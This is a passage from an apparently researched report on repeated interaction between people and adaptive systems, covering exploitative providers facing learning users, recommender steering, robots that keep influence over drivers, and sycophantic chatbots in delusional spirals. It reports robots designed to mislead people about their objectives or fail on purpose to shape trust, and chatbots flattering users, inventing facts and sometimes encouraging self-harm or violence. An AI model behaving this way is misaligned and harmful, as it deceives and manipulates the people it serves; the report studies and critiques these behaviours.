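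This user meets the no-regret standard, because no single option used in all 100 rounds would have earned more than zero. A stricter standard, no swap regret, requires that the learner could not have done better by replacing one of its choices with another in every round where it made that choice. The user fails this test, since staying away would have been better in each of the 33 rounds of light use. Deng and colleagues prove that nobody playing against a learner with no swap regret can earn more than the Stackelberg value, plus a margin that becomes negligible in a long game. The same limit holds if the learner has only two options, or if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Without the option of light use, for example, the provider's best commitment would be to exploit the user in a random third of rounds, which earns an average of 3 a round. Switching to exploitation after 50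 good rounds would earn an average of only about 2.25 a round, because the user would stay away after 25 rounds of exploitation.

The advantage can persist. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) notes that in some games the extra gain against mean-based learners grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Facing several learners can limit the planner's gains. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game in which a planner facing two learners earns less than the Stackelberg value. This offers little protection to most chatbot users, because those learners also play against each other, whereas one person's chats rarely affect another's. A provider that can tailor its conduct to each user is in effect playing many separate two-player games.

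All this describes what a planner could do and is not evidence that any provider does it. But a company would produce the same pattern without planning to if it served users well while it was growing and exploited them once it needed revenue. Users who judge the company by their overall experience would be slow to react.

### Users who steer the platform

Sometimes the platform learns about the user while the user plans ahead. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models a user who considers what the platform will infer when choosing how to behave. The platform first commits to rules for updating its estimate of the user and for turning that estimate into recommendations. In each round, the platform recommends something, the user responds, and the platform updates its estimate by Bayes' rule.

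A naive user in this model does whatever is best at the moment. A strategic user works out which estimate the platform will eventually reach under each way of behaving, then chooses the behaviour with the best long-run result, allowing for the effort of acting against their immediate inclinations.

The main example is a film service that sorts viewers into three types: those who watch only horror, only comedy, or anything. Suppose a viewer likes 80 per cent of the horror films and 20 per cent of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the service will classify her as someone who watches anything and show her equal amounts of both, and she will like half of what she sees. If she ignores all the comedies, even those she would enjoy, the service will show her almost only horror, and she will like about 80 per cent of it. The service also gains, because it earns money from clicks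 and she now clicks more often.

The service can wrongly predict what will happen if it changes what it shows. According to its data, this viewer never watches comedies, so it predicts that she will click much less if it shows her fewer violent films. But she might start clicking on the comedies she had been ignoring. Cen and colleagues prove that a platform in this position can expect a change to lower its earnings when the change would raise them. Even with a very flexible model of each user, and a new algorithm almost identical to the old one, the prediction can be about as wrong as possible.

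Adding another type of viewer to the service's list can also backfire. The viewer got what she wanted because the service misclassified her in a way that helped her. If the new type fits her behaviour more closely but leads to worse recommendations, she loses that benefit and may respond by clicking less.

None of this happens with naive users, whose clicks reflect their tastes under any algorithm. A platform therefore benefits from being what the paper calls trustworthy, meaning that its users gain nothing by steering it and get at least a certain benefit from behaving naturally. The proofs assume that users know exactly how the algorithm works, which hardly anyone does. Cen and colleagues expect mistaken beliefs about the algorithm to make the problems worse, but leave that case for later work.

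### How many users are strategic

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment that tested whether people behave this way. The researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it, and analysed data from the 657 who remained after exclusions for technical faults, failed attention checks and extreme values. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions with randomly selected songs. The player did not adapt to their behaviour, so any difference between groups came from what the researchers had told them.

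The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the study was about the musical tastes of people in general. Before the second session, they told one third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The remaining third received no such information.

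People who had heard about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 among those who had heard about listening time. People who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have sacrificed some enjoyment to give the algorithm more information.

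The effect of expecting recommendations is good evidence of strategic behaviour, because those participants had something to gain later. The effect of being told what the algorithm tracks is harder to interpret. If people responded to that information to get better recommendations, it should have affected them more when they expected recommendations. The researchers found no clear sign of this, which they call surprising. Perhaps people rate songs out of habit, or perhaps some were being helpful. The researchers argue against the second explanation because people who were told only about listening time also rated fewer songs, although nobody had mentioned ratings to them. But people who hear that listening time counts for more might reasonably conclude that ratings count for less.

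In a survey afterwards, many participants described steering the services they use at home. One had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated, because they liked the band. Others kept several accounts or used private browsing to protect their recommendations. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times and put the share of strategic users at about 47 per cent, but the share varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

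In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) instead think that strategic behaviour by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". They consider it much more likely among the people who make and sell the content.

Part of this disagreement is over the meaning of "strategic". Boutilier and colleagues discuss a listener who picks a song they don't much like in order to hear more by the same artist. They count this as ordinary planning if the listener thinks the system follows fixed rules or is trying to help, and as strategic only if the listener is trying to outwit it. In this report, the listener counts as strategic either way, because they act now to change how the system will treat them later. In both cases, the click gives the platform a misleading record of the listener's taste.

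The remaining disagreement is about how common such behaviour is and how far ahead people look. Boutilier and colleagues say what they expect but don't measure it. The experiment shows that average behaviour shifts when people think it will affect what they get, but it can't show how many people changed their behaviour. Because participants used a music player for only ten minutes, it also reveals little about whether people keep up the effort for months. Many users probably do some simple steering, such as avoiding a video so that they aren't shown more like it, but very few are likely to do anything like the long-run calculation in the model. Steering may matter less with chatbots, because users can ask for something different.

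### People and algorithms in the same game

Experiments in which people play against algorithms show which conditional strategies people use. Many of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

For a long time, most algorithms learned too slowly to play repeated games with people. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) tested a faster one, S++, in *Learning in Repeated Games*. It chose among ready-made strategies as the game went on. The 58 participants, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, played four different games of 50 to 57 rounds without knowing whether their partner was a person. S++ did about as well against people as people did against each other. Two copies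 of S++ earned more together than two people did, because the people often failed to find a compromise.

Results have often been worse when people know they are playing a machine. In experiments where players meet only once and can't talk, people expect an AI partner to be as cooperative as a person, yet they cooperate with it less and feel less guilty about exploiting it. Until recently, it was unclear whether this "machine penalty" persists when players meet repeatedly and can talk.

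Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested this with 234 students between March and June 2026. Each student played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2 and the rest against another student. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player nothing. After every round there was an 80 per cent chance of another. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if that chance is at least (37 − 30)/(37 − 17), or 35 per cent.

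Students cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 per cent of rounds when there was no conversation. A chat before the first round raised this to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. With a chat before every round, students cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another student, although the gap was no longer clear by the last three games. So students who could talk to their partner showed no sign of cooperating less with a machine than with a person.

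Anwar and Georgalos ran the sessions without chat and the sessions between students in Birmingham. They ran the other two conditions in Lancaster because they had run out of participants in Birmingham. Every comparison between chat and no chat, or between AI and human partners, therefore also compares two universities. The difference in location is very unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, but it could explain a gap of 8.

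The students also seem to have used different strategies against the two kinds of partner. When they could talk before every round, the most common strategy against another student was tit-for-tat, with an estimated share of 40 per cent. Against GPT-5.2, tit-for-tat was absent and the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation, also at 40 per cent, compared with 15 per cent against another student. These estimates are rough, because a player who would retaliate behaves the same as one who wouldn't until the partner defects. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so the students had little reason to be wary.

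Students in the other conditions used quite different strategies. Without chat, about 40 per cent always defected. With a single chat at the start, more than half followed grim trigger, which is almost the opposite of going by the overall average. The provider in the earlier example, who behaves well for 50 rounds and then turns exploitative, would lose such a player's cooperation after one bad round. But these students saw every move their partner made, which few users of AI products can do.

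Students kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish a partner who defected. If users also carried out only about half of their threats to leave a provider, then in the example with δ = 0.9, their chance of noticing exploitation would have to be at least 1/3, instead of 1/6, for honesty to be the provider's better strategy.

No student in this experiment faced an AI that built up trust and then abused it, which is when unconditional cooperation would hurt the student. A student who kept cooperating with a defecting partner would earn nothing, while the partner would earn 37 points a round. The games were also short, averaging five rounds, and GPT-5.2 started each one with no memory of earlier games.

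Language models have so far been poor substitutes for people in longer games. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with earlier data on people over 100 rounds. When players kept changing partners, people cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) tested older chatbots on the trust game and found that they differed more from people when the game was repeated than when it was played once. A test that used such models as simulated users would probably overstate how trusting people are.

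## Robots and people who adapt to them

An autonomous car needs to merge into a lane where the traffic has left only a small gap. Waiting for a larger one could take a long time, so its planning software evaluates edging over the line. The software's model of the driver in that lane predicts that the driver will slow down on seeing the car come across. The car edges over, the driver brakes, and the merge succeeds.

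Roboticists often plan such manoeuvres as a Stackelberg game in which the car moves first. The software works out the driver's best response to each path the car could take, then picks the path that gives the car the highest reward. This relies on a fixed model of the driver, which predicts the same response to the same manoeuvre every time.

That is a reasonable model of a first encounter. The driver doesn't know whether the car would stop, and a crash is far worse than a few seconds' delay, so braking is sensible. But a car designed to avoid collisions will usually back off if the driver keeps going, and drivers can discover this by not braking. They can also learn where the car tends to merge and move to another lane beforehand.

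### Thirty-six drives beside the same car

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested how long the first response lasts. People shared a simulated road with an autonomous car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online. They watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Ten others drove in a laboratory with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far along the road they got. Everyone earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. The car was rewarded for slowing them down without a collision.

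Online participants passed the car more often in the last encounter than in the first on the highway and at the intersection. There was no clear change at the roundabout, where they rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had right of way. The laboratory drivers got further by the last encounter in all three settings. The researchers conclude that the online participants came to ignore the car's manoeuvres, while the laboratory drivers learned to anticipate and avoid them.

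The laboratory drivers had practised on empty roads until they reached expert scores, so they weren't just getting used to the controls. They may still have been learning to drive beside another car, whatever its software did. A comparison group driving beside a car that didn't try to slow them would have helped to settle this. The objection applies less to the online result, because choosing from a menu takes no driving skill.

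Influence faded here because people learned from each encounter, whereas in the persuasion experiments it faded as time passed after a conversation. Conditions for learning were ideal because people could see within seconds whether passing had worked, while someone who takes a chatbot's career advice may wait years to find out whether it was good.

### Planning around a hidden strategy

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, replace the fixed model with one in which the driver can change. At any moment the driver has a strategy (z), such as driving defensively or aggressively. The car's actions can change that strategy according to the driver's response rules (φ), such as becoming defensive when the car cuts in. Many earlier models let the strategy change but kept the response rules fixed. In the new framework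 the rules can change too, so a driver whom the car has cut off ten times may start to speed up instead.

The car's sensors detect where both vehicles are and what the driver just did, but not z or φ. The software therefore assigns a probability to each possibility and revises it after every observation. Suppose a defensive driver yields 90 per cent of the time and an aggressive one 30 per cent, and the software starts by treating the two as equally likely. If the driver refuses to yield, the probability that the driver is defensive falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.35), or 12.5 per cent. If the driver yields, it rises to 75 per cent. If the car hangs back, the probabilities change little, because either kind of driver would carry on.

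A merge therefore changes the positions of the vehicles, may change the driver, and provides information about the driver. The software has to weigh all three effects to earn the most reward over the whole series of encounters. This is a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a planning problem in which each action affects the next state and the planner can observe only part of the state.

A simpler example, also with invented numbers, shows what planning ahead adds. The probability p that a driver yields to a forced merge starts at 0.9. Each forced merge lowers p by 0.1, and each time the car waits instead, p rises by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.9. A forced merge scores 1 point if the driver yields and −2 if not, because the car then has to brake hard and drop back. Waiting scores 0. The average score for a merge is 3p − 2, so merging is better than waiting in a single encounter only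 when p is above two thirds. The table shows how three kinds of planning score over ten encounters.

| How the software plans | Forced merges | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that p is always 0.9 | 10 | −6.5 |
| Knows p, considers only the current encounter | 6 | 1.5 |
| Knows p, considers all ten encounters | 6 | 3.9 |

The fixed model predicts a total of 7, but by the tenth encounter the driver never yields. Software that uses p but doesn't look ahead merges three times in a row, then alternates between waiting and merging at a p of 0.7, where a merge is barely worthwhile. The planner that looks ahead waits after each merge until p is back at 0.9. It merges twice in a row only at the end, when there are no later encounters to affect. It forces as many merges as the short-sighted version but earns more than twice as much.

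Sagheb and colleagues tested their framework on a simulated driver with a similar rule. The driver became more assertive once the car had merged in front of it in more than three of the last six encounters, and reverted after a crash. Over 100 encounters, the new planner slowed the driver more and had fewer collisions than the Stackelberg version. But the planner's model of the driver contained the same two roles that the simulated driver switched between, and real drivers may change in ways that no designer has listed.

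### The drone and the driving simulator

Experiments with people are a better test of whether a robot can keep its influence. In one, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to collect blocks for a tower while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. Each person encountered two versions of the drone, 25 times each. The Stackelberg version always gave way at the same distance. The other earned extra reward for keeping people uncertain about its objective, and in practice it switched at random between giving way early and giving way only at close range. This unpredictable drone spent significantly less time reversing out of people's way than the Stackelberg version did.

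Sagheb and colleagues published this experiment in 2022 and again in 2025, when they presented the unpredictable controller as a simplified version of their new framework, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. A drone that sometimes gives way only at close range may also reverse less even if people walk exactly as they did before, which could explain the result. A third version that always gave way at close range would have tested this. The predictable drone also did not clearly lose influence over time. It reversed for longer in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

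The driving experiment in the 2025 paper is a stronger test. Twenty people each drove beside three versions of an autonomous car, meeting each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One version used the Stackelberg game, another added random noise to the same plan, and the third used the full framework. People made less progress beside the full-framework car in both settings. That car also had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway. After 30 encounters, drivers had found ways around the other two cars, but the full-framework car could still cross the intersection ahead of them.

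Participants rated the third car as harder to predict than the other two and said they had changed their own driving more because of it. Adding noise alone did not produce either effect.

The statistical tests appear to treat the 600 drives in each setting as separate observations, although only 20 people made them, so the results are less certain than the very small p-values suggest. Each encounter also began as soon as the previous one ended, so the experiment shows what people learn from 30 encounters in a row, but not how much they would remember from one day's commute to the next.

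### Influence at the expense of trust

Some of the same researchers now argue that robots that keep their influence by being unpredictable make people trust them less and feel less comfortable near them (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026, *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*). Their controller tracks the driver's current strategy and a more slowly changing belief about whether the car will give way. It uses 20 guesses about the belief, each paired with 50 guesses about the strategy, and gives more weight to those that best fit what the driver does. A single setting determines how far the planner favours keeping the driver uncertain over making the car easy to read. Whatever the setting, the planner rejects paths that it predicts are too likely to cause a collision or a failed merge.

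Thirty people drove beside three versions of this car in a simulator, for 20 merges each. One version was always easy to read, and one was designed to always keep the driver uncertain. The third was normally easy to read, but switched to keeping the driver uncertain when fewer than 60 per cent of its last five merges had succeeded or when its software estimated that the driver expected it to give way. The table shows the median ratings on a seven-point scale.

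| Version of the car | Trust | Comfort | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Switching | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Hard to read | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The easy-to-read car lost influence as people learned to take advantage of it. The switching car held drivers back about as much as the hard-to-read one, and people trusted it more. Mun and colleagues describe this as preserving trust, but that overstates the result, because the median trust rating was 3, below the midpoint of the scale. People also reported as much discomfort with the switching car as with the hard-to-read one.

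The researchers also simulated a car that was predictable but assertive. The simulated driver made as much progress beside it as beside the car that predictably gave way, and about 28 per cent more than beside the unpredictable one. The researchers conclude that a car's influence depends on its predictability and not on whether drivers expect it to yield. But they had programmed the simulated driver to become aggressive whenever it remained confident about what the car would do, so the result largely follows from that rule. A real driver who is certain that a lorry won't stop has a strong reason to give way to it.

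The team also ran the switching controller on a real vehicle, which repeatedly merged in front of a human driver. This test showed that the software runs fast enough, but the team compared the controller with the older ones only in simulation.

### Earlier robots that corrected expectations

Earlier researchers used similar mathematics to give people a more accurate idea of what a robot could do. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 60 people clear a table with a robot arm over three rounds. The farther of two bottles was too heavy for the arm when full of water, but the participants didn't know this. If the arm tried to take both bottles, it failed and the pair scored nothing that round. The person would then probably empty the bottle in the next round, and the pair could score 4 points. If the arm took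 only the near bottle, it knocked a bin off the table and the pair scored 1. Once the person had learned to move the bin, taking only the near bottle scored 3.

The researchers assumed that a person has a 90 per cent chance of learning from what the arm does. On that assumption, trying for both bottles every time earns about 7.6 points over three rounds, while always taking the near one earns 6.8. The planner therefore let the arm fail in the first round. Teams scored 42 to 52 per cent more this way than with a robot built on the assumption that people would learn all its limitations from any one action.

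*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) treats trust as the hidden quantity. A robot cleared bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table, and its human partner could step in at any point. The glass was worth 3 points if the robot succeeded and −9 if it failed, so leaving it to the robot made sense only for someone at least 75 per cent sure of success. The planner had the robot move the plastic bottles first, where failure lost no points, and the glass last. Compared with starting with the glass, this order reduced interventions on the glass by 31 per cent among 201 people who watched videos online, and by 71 per cent among 20 who worked with a real robot.

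More trust was not always better. In a simulation where the robot would fail with the glass nine times out of ten, its best plan was to fail with the bottles on purpose, so that an overly trusting partner would take over before it reached the glass. This gave the partner a more accurate view of the robot's ability to handle the glass, but only by misrepresenting its ability to handle bottles. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) describes a more straightforward approach, calibrating what the person and the robot believe about each other's intentions and abilities. This improved both teamwork and trust over several encounters.

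In the table-clearing studies, the person and the robot shared a score, so correcting the person's expectations also improved the robot's score. In the driving studies, the robot's goals conflicted with the driver's, and the robot did better when the driver couldn't tell what it would do.

### When influence should fade

Whether fading influence is good or bad depends on what the robot uses it for. The participants who learned to get past the car were protecting themselves from a machine whose reward rose as they slowed down. But a car that can never get anyone to make room may be stuck at a junction, and drivers may start to take advantage of it. A robot that can maintain its influence avoids that problem, but it also keeps people from learning to defend themselves against it.

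Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, describe a related way a robot could exploit people. People often assume that a robot's actions reveal its objective, and a robot that accounts for this assumption can benefit from it. This isn't necessarily harmful, since in their study a robot that planned for people to trust it communicated more and increased their involvement. Sagheb and colleagues (2022) go further, proposing that robots "may mislead humans" about their objectives to stay influential.

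Sagheb and colleagues defend this work by arguing that robots will inevitably influence the people around them. A self-driving car that always gives way teaches drivers to push in front of it, and one that repeatedly cuts in may make drivers more aggressive. Ignoring these effects doesn't prevent them, so it is better for designers to model and regulate them.

This is a good reason to predict a robot's influence, but a weaker reason to maintain that influence after people have found a way around it. Under the 2025 paper's definition, a robot's behaviour is influential if it changes what a person does and increases the robot's own reward, whether or not the person benefits. The paper describes the car as meant to keep drivers at a safe speed, but in the driving experiments the car's reward falls as the driver's speed rises, with a penalty for collisions. A car that brought someone to a standstill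 on an empty highway would therefore score better than one that kept them at the speed limit. Designers could write a better reward, but they would first have to notice the problem. Drivers who keep finding ways around the car are a useful warning, and a planner that defeats their efforts makes that warning easier to miss.

Cars may also be able to coordinate with drivers without hiding their intentions. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which a virtual self-driving car discouraged drivers from bullying it by punishing those who did. Like the threats in repeated games, such a policy works better if people understand it. Researchers have yet to compare it with the 2025 and 2026 controllers in an experiment with people.

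The evidence on both sides comes from small groups, often of university students, who mostly drove simulated cars and lost points for crashing. Each person dealt with one robot at a time. On a real road, a driver might rarely meet the same car twice but could meet the same software every day in different cars.

Influence may be less likely to fade when a robot helps people than when it gets in their way. Someone whose household robot reminds them to take their medicine has little reason to work around it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of robots that adapt to their users, suggests that a loss of autonomy in a brief encounter may be reversible, but that long-term use can make delegation normal and lead to dependence. There is little evidence from public settings to test this. According to *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026), most field studies examine isolated encounters or combine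 data from different users, and few follow the same people as they return.

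## How repeated agreement from a chatbot strengthens false beliefs

Someone who asks a chatbot whether they have made a breakthrough in physics has no quick way to test the answer. If the chatbot agrees, the person may return the next day more confident, state the idea more firmly and hear agreement again. Researchers use the term "delusional spiral" for long chatbot conversations that leave a person dangerously confident in an outlandish belief.

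*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. He began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025, and within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

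The usual explanation is sycophancy, which training tends to produce because people rate agreeable replies highly. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could cause a spiral into false belief even in someone who reasons well.

### One round of the model

The user in the model wants to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. They are safe, but she starts out undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps:

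1. The user states a view, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70 per cent chance of saying so.
2. The bot draws two facts, which are like two headlines from the day's news. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards safety if vaccines are safe, and a 2/5 chance if they are dangerous.
3. The bot reports one fact. When it is impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the view the user has just stated, and makes something up if necessary.
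4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is always impartial.

A message that points towards danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5), so it multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. Starting from even odds, one such message takes her to 60 per cent confidence and a second to 69 per cent. A message pointing the other way cancels one of them. Eleven net confirmations give odds of about 86 to 1 and twelve give about 130 to 1, so she needs twelve to pass 99 per cent confidence (99 to 1).

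The more confident she is in the false view, the more often she states it and the more support she gets for it, even though the bot has no goal of convincing her. The table shows the chance, derived from the model's rules, that the next message supports the false view.

| User's confidence in the false view | Impartial bot | Sycophantic half the time, may invent facts | Sycophantic half the time, true facts only |
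|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 42% |
| 80% | 40% | 60% | 47% |
| 90% | 40% | 65% | 50% |
| 98% | 40% | 69% | 52% |

Most messages from an impartial bot support the truth whatever the user believes, so she tends to find it. If the bot is sycophantic half the time and may invent facts, a false belief becomes self-reinforcing once she is more than 60 per cent confident in it. A single misleading message at the start raises her confidence to exactly 60 per cent. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements suggesting that leading chatbots are sycophantic in 50 to 70 per cent of replies.

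### Results by degree of sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, from never to always. They counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent confident in the false view.

When the bot was impartial, the user very rarely became certain of the false answer. Based on the model's numbers, this can happen in at most about one conversation in 130. It was significantly more common when the bot was sycophantic in 10 per cent of rounds, and the rate kept rising with sycophancy, reaching half of all conversations when the bot was always sycophantic. The messages from a bot that is always sycophantic contain no information about vaccines, and the user is equally likely to become certain of either answer. If the conversation goes on long enough, she has about a 74 per cent chance of ending up convinced of the first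 view she stated.

The researchers also simulated a bot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. This bot also made some users certain of the false view, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic bot did at every level above zero. Agreement therefore adds to the damage that invented facts do alone.

### True statements and warned users

Preventing a bot from inventing facts would not fully solve the problem, because a sycophantic bot can still choose which true fact to report. When the user states the false view, the bot can report a fact that supports it if at least one of its two facts does. The chance of this is 1 − (3/5)², or 64 per cent, whereas an impartial bot would report such a fact 40 per cent of the time. The user is misled because she assumes the fact was chosen at random.

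This remedy helps considerably. If the bot is sycophantic half the time but limited to true facts, the false belief starts to reinforce itself only above about 92 per cent confidence. Even so, false certainty was significantly more common than with an impartial bot when the bot was sycophantic at least 10 per cent of the time.

The other remedy is to warn the user. The informed user in the model knows that the bot may be sycophantic but not how often, and she estimates this from how closely its replies follow her own views. At every level of sycophancy, she was less likely than an uninformed user to become certain of the false view. Her risk was still significantly above the baseline when the bot was sycophantic in 10 to 50 per cent of rounds, and it declined from 60 per cent of rounds onwards. She soon notices constant flattery and discounts it, but she has reason to listen to a bot that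 is often impartial. Combining the remedies didn't remove the risk either. A bot limited to true facts misled the informed user more often than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect than invention.

The paper's title makes this sound worse than it is. The unwarned user is ideal only in how she updates her beliefs, because she starts out wrongly certain that the bot is impartial. The informed user understands how the bot works, and Bayes' rule limits her risk. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible, she can reach 99 per cent confidence in something false in at most about one conversation in 100. Most of the effect in the model therefore comes from misplaced trust. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1 per cent of a billion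 users is a million people.

Real people may also make less use of a warning than the informed user does. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was sycophantic, and so did Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery. Both continued to spiral anyway. In experiments, some people who notice sycophancy become more sceptical, while others accept it or even like it.

### Other sources, leaving, and stranger beliefs

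The user in the model hears only from the bot. Suppose that after each reply she also came across one randomly chosen true fact elsewhere and gave it the same weight as the reply. With the bot that is sycophantic half the time and may invent facts, the confidence at which her false belief starts to reinforce itself would rise from 60 to 80 per cent. With two outside facts per reply, she would on average move towards the truth, whatever she believed. Friends and newspapers are therefore a strong protection, but someone who exchanges hundreds of messages a day with a chatbot and has stopped seeing friends gets far less than one outside fact per reply.

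The simulated user also never leaves during the 100 rounds. Some real users would get bored or irritated by the agreement and leave, so the model overstates the risk for them. It may understate the risk for those who enjoy the agreement and stay for thousands of messages.

The model fits doubts about vaccines better than it fits the belief that the universe is false. A user who gave a claim a 1 in 1,000 chance at the start would need 29 net confirmations to reach 99 per cent, and at first she would state it in only one round out of 1,000. People probably reach very strange beliefs through a series of smaller claims, some of which the chatbot may supply, and a model with a single yes-or-no question can't represent that series.

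The bot in the model also changes sides as soon as the user does. According to *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which analyses delusional conversations between people and chatbots, real chatbots change position less readily. People and chatbots influenced each other, but the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did most to sustain delusional content. When a user expresses doubt, a real chatbot might therefore defend its earlier replies, whereas the bot in the model would offer some support for the truth.

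### What people learn from a biased machine

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used simple visual tasks to test whether real people's judgement shifts with repeated exposure to an AI system, which simulations can't show.

In one experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition system on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65 per cent of new groups. The system exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent, and leaning towards the more common answer improves predictions when the evidence is noisy. It didn't exaggerate the same 3-point bias when the training labels were otherwise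 accurate, but it classified every group as more sad when the labels were random apart from that bias.

Another 50 people then judged 300 groups, each time giving their own answer before seeing the system's, so they could not copy it. Working alone, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. With the system, the figure rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block of trials to 61.4 per cent in the last, about three quarters of the way to the system's own rate.

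People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change. This was partly because those answers were less biased, but how the answers were labelled also mattered. When the researchers presented people's answers as coming from an AI system, the share of "more sad" judgements rose from 49.0 to 54.6 per cent.

In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm overestimated this by about 25 points. Over five blocks of working with it, 50 people overestimated by an average of 5 points, about a fifth of its bias, and their error grew from block to block. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate, again in answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's. When 120 people tried both, the two algorithms influenced them equally, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

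This is good evidence that repeated exposure changes people's own judgement without their fully realizing it. It is weaker evidence about spirals. The systems had a fixed bias and didn't adapt to anyone, so people were learning from a source they trusted, without any flattery. The researchers also didn't feed the later answers back into the system, so they tested one pass from people to machine to people rather than a repeated loop. Finally, the task was to judge whether a group of strangers looked sad, and few people have firm prior views about that.

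### Chat logs from people who spiralled

The closest evidence on beliefs that matter to people comes from their own conversations with chatbots. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

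The researchers developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots do, such as "user endorses delusion", and used a language model to apply them to every message. They checked 560 of the model's decisions against their own, and these matched the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time, so the frequencies are approximate. They also read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts.

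Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. The chatbot described the user or their ideas as having grand significance in 37.5 per cent of its messages, and implied that it was sentient in 21.2 per cent. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to become romantic.

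The safety failures were less frequent but more serious. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence in 17 per cent of them. The paper gives two different figures for how often the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence, 17 per cent and 33 per cent.

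Moore and colleagues selected people whose chatbot use had gone wrong, recruiting them through public announcements, word of mouth and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. They excluded logs without signs of delusion. The sample has no logs from people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well, so we cannot tell which of these patterns are specific to spirals. Sycophancy, for example, appeared in well over half of the chatbot's messages, but it might be nearly as common in ordinary conversations.

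### What long conversations do to the chatbot

The chatbot's behaviour also changes as a conversation grows, because it tends to continue the patterns in earlier messages. The original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words at once, so it soon lost the beginning of a long conversation. Some current models can take in more than a million tokens, the pieces of words that models process.

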